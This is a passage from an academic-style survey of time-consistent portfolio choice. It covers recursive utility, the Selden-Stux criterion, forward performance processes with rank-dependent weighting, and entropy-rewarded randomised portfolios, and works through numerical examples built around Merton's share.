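Recursive utility gives up reduction instead. An investor with recursive utility evaluates the future one step at a time. In the discrete-time form that Duffie and Epstein (1992), in *Asset Pricing with Stochastic Differential Utility*, take as their starting point, the value of a plan at date t is

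V(t) = W(c(t), m[V(t+1)]),

where c is consumption, m turns the uncertain value at the next date into a certainty equivalent, and the function W combines the two. David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced preferences of this kind in 1978, and Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed the version that economists use most. For an investor who cares only about final wealth, the recursion is V(t) = m[V(t+1)], starting from V(T) = W(T).

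Plans are then consistent even if m violates the independence axiom. If the investor can improve her plan in one state at date t + 1, then V(t+1) rises in that state and stays the same in the others. Since m rises when any outcome improves, V(t) cannot fall. The best plan today therefore consists of the best continuations, and dynamic programming works. In *Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Risk Aversion*, Skiadas (2008) defines dynamic consistency as this property.

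In exchange, the investor cares about how a lottery unfolds. The weighted-utility investor values D at 5.86 million if its outcome is drawn all at once. If it is drawn in the two stages of the tree, she first replaces L by its certainty equivalent of 92.5 million and then values D at 5.81 million. She values C at 5.82 million either way, so in the tree she plans to take the sure 100 million and later takes it.

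| Response to the second tree | Choice at the decision | What the investor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The same as in the first tree | Allais's pair of choices |
| Resolute choice | L | Consequentialism |
| Sophisticated choice | The sure 100 million | Consistency |
| Recursive utility | The sure 100 million | Reduction |

In continuous time, the recursion removes the inconsistency but also makes the investor who averages her certainty equivalents for risk aversions 2 and 6 value a portfolio as a CRRA investor with γ = 4 would. She valued an initial 100, with 37.5% in stock for twenty years, at 126.0 in one step and at 125.6 in two steps of ten years. As the steps get shorter, her value approaches the CRRA investor's 125.2. A short step has almost no variance, so each self judges the next step as the last self would, using the effective risk aversion at v = 0, which is 4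 here.

The same reasoning applies to any smooth, scale-invariant m. Over a short interval dt it deducts half of some constant γ times the variance, so the value of the plan moves by

dV/V = (γ/2)s² dt + s dB,

where s is the volatility of V. It follows that V^(1−γ) has no drift, and since V(T) = W(T), V is simply the CRRA certainty equivalent of final wealth. The investor's attitude to large lotteries that she draws all at once may still violate expected utility. Her attitude to wealth that changes continuously does not, and with constant opportunities she holds Merton's share. For the mixture of utility functions that share is 37.5% at every date, whereas the equilibrium starts at 33%.

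If the investor also consumes along the way, recursive utility can separate her risk aversion from her willingness to move consumption between dates. Under ordinary discounted expected utility, the second determines the first. To illustrate the problem, Skiadas compares one coin toss that fixes a high or low standard of living for 99 years with a separate toss each year. The annual tosses seem much less risky, but discounted expected utility ranks the two as equal. Duffie and Epstein's continuous-time version of recursive utility has one function for choices without risk and another for the penalty on the variance of V. Skiadas shows that if opportunities and risk aversion follow a known path, the stock share depends only on the variance penalty and is again Merton's, while the rate of consumption depends on both functions.

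Merton's rule fails if m has a kink. Skiadas also considers a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of each shock. The investor then maximises aλ − κ|a| − γa²/2, where κ measures the strength of the kink, so her exposure is (λ − κ)/γ if λ exceeds κ and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.3, κ = 0.1 and γ = 4, she holds 25% in stock. Skiadas has to weaken the kink as the steps become shorter to get this result. For disappointment aversion, the recursion restores consistency but doesn't solve the main problem, because a chain of Gul's certainty equivalents with a fixed β would still keep her out of the market.

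There is also evidence against the attitude to when uncertainty is resolved. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, cite a calculation that, under one standard set of parameters, people would give up about 30% of lifetime consumption to have their uncertainty resolved early, even if they could do nothing with the information. They also cite an experiment in which about 40% of subjects did not care about timing, and the timing premium that the theory predicted for each subject was negatively correlated with the premium that the experimenters estimated.

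### When resolute, naive and sophisticated investors agree

Kubler and colleagues avoid this attitude to timing by using a criterion that Larry Selden and Ivar Stux proposed in 1978. The investor calculates the certainty equivalent of her consumption at each future date, assuming constant relative risk aversion. She then adds up the discounted utilities of these amounts, using a second utility function that reflects her willingness to move consumption between dates. She is indifferent to when she learns the outcome, but in general her plans are time-inconsistent.

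The inconsistency disappears if, at every date, the certainty-equivalent return on the best portfolio for the next period is the same whatever has happened so far. This return may change from date to date along a known path. Kubler and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient if both utility functions are power functions or logarithms. The working-paper version, *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk* (2019), defines consistency as the case in which resolute, naive and sophisticated investors make the same choices.

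Suppose there are three periods and the stock may rise or fall in the first. If the certainty-equivalent return in the next period is the same after a rise and after a fall, the investor's problem after a rise is a scaled-up copy of the problem after a fall. The investor saves the same fraction of wealth and chooses the same portfolio in both cases. Today's self can then replace all the branches with a single path of sure returns, and choosing consumption along that path causes no conflict with later selves under ordinary discounting. Returns that are independent over time, as in Merton's market, satisfy this condition on certainty-equivalent returns. With CARA utility, it is enough that the interest rate is known in advance, however the stock behaves.

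When the condition holds, an investor with Epstein and Zin's recursive utility and the same two utility functions makes the same choices. The two criteria still imply different preferences about learning outcomes early, but the investor in a portfolio problem cannot choose when to learn them. An observer who sees only the portfolio and consumption therefore cannot tell which criterion the investor uses.

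Kubler and colleagues also measure how much an investor loses by being sophisticated instead of resolute when the condition fails, using a published calibration of asset prices and a relative risk aversion of 10. The loss depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily the investor moves consumption between dates. The loss is very small when the elasticity is at most 0.5, about 1% when the elasticity is between 0.5 and 0.75, and about 4% when the elasticity is 1.5.

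These results do not resolve the mean-variance investor's time inconsistency. If only final wealth matters, the criterion of Selden and Stux reduces to expected utility, so the conflict it can produce comes from combining several dates. The three types coincide because they have no reason to choose differently in that market, whereas with mean-variance preferences they choose very different portfolios even in Merton's market.

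### Preferences that move forward

The usual approach fixes a utility function for date T and works backwards. Marek Musiela and Thaleia Zariphopoulou proposed starting with today's utility function and constructing later ones from it. The rule is that expected utility must stay constant under the best strategy and must never rise under any other. For CRRA utility, one solution is

U(t, x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ) · exp[−((1−γ)/(2γ)) ∫₀ᵗ λ(s)² ds].

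The exponential cancels the gain available from the market at each moment. The best exposure is λ/γ, which is Merton's rule, and the investor needs no terminal date or forecast. The rule holds even if λ varies randomly, because the adjustment of the utility function replaces the hedging demand.

*Time-consistent investment under model uncertainty*, a 2013 paper on investors who distrust their model of the market, finds that optimal strategies may still be inconsistent under this construction. They are consistent if the penalties the investor attaches to alternative models are compatible with one another over time.

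Xue Dong He, Moris Strub and Zariphopoulou extended the idea to rank-dependent utility. Their investor has a utility function for every date and a weighting function for every interval between two dates. Angoshtari and Duan (2024), in *Rank-Dependent Predictable Forward Performance Processes*, report that the restriction is severe. Either the investor never holds any stock, or the slope of the weighting function must be proportional to a power k of the market's state-price density.

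In a market with known coefficients, this leaves only Wang transforms,

w(p) = N(N⁻¹(p) − k√Λ),

where Λ is the integral of λ² over the interval. The weights then have the same effect as believing that the market price of risk is (1 − k)λ. Beliefs of this kind fit together over time, which is why the plans are consistent. With CRRA utility, the investor holds 1 − k times Merton's share. If k = ½ and γ = 4, that is 18.75%. The weights on bad outcomes must grow with the length of the interval: in the running example, the worst 1% of outcomes gets a weight of 1.5% over one year and 4.9% over twenty.

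The market price of risk thus determines how an investor may distort probabilities, although one would expect this to depend on her psychology. For positive k she must also underweight the best outcomes, which rules out the inverse-S shape that many experiments suggest. The criterion is time-consistent mainly because it excludes the weighting functions that made rank-dependent utility interesting.

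Angoshtari and Duan relax the restriction by letting the investor update her preferences only at fixed dates, for instance when a financial adviser consults her again. She can choose a new weighting function for each period, which may depend on events. Within a period, she chooses a pattern of end-of-period wealth and trades to reach it, so she still needs to commit, but only until the next update.

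### A taste for randomising

Under all these criteria the investor picks one portfolio at each moment. In experiments, people who face the same choice several times often vary their answers, and some will pay to have a coin decide. In *Merton's Problem with Recursive Perturbed Utility*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2026) model an investor who likes such variation. At each moment she draws the share of her wealth to hold in stock from a probability distribution she chooses, and receives a reward proportional to the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is.

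Adding this reward to the expected utility of final wealth does not work when γ is below 1. Utility then has a lower bound, so even ruin lowers it by only a limited amount, while the entropy reward grows without limit as she spreads out her choices. She would therefore randomise as much as possible. To avoid this, Dai and colleagues use a recursive criterion, in which the weight on randomising depends on the value of the plan. For γ above 1, further randomising is worth less to her the more she has already randomised.

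The best distribution is normal, with variance τ/(γσ²), where τ is the strength of the taste. In a market with known coefficients, its mean is Merton's share. With γ = 4 and τ = 0.001, the investor holds 37.5% in the stock on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Her choices vary less when she is more risk-averse or the stock is more volatile.

The mean portfolio moves away from Merton's solution when a random factor drives the market and is correlated with the stock, because randomising changes the value of future opportunities and so changes the investor's hedging demand. The mean does not move under log utility, which has no hedging demand. For small τ, the shift in the mean is proportional to τ and the resulting loss of wealth is proportional to τ². This loss excludes the effect of the noise around the mean. In the constant market, where the mean does not shift,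 the extra variance lowers the growth of her certainty equivalent by τ/2 a year. That is 0.05% in the example, or about 1% of her wealth over twenty years.
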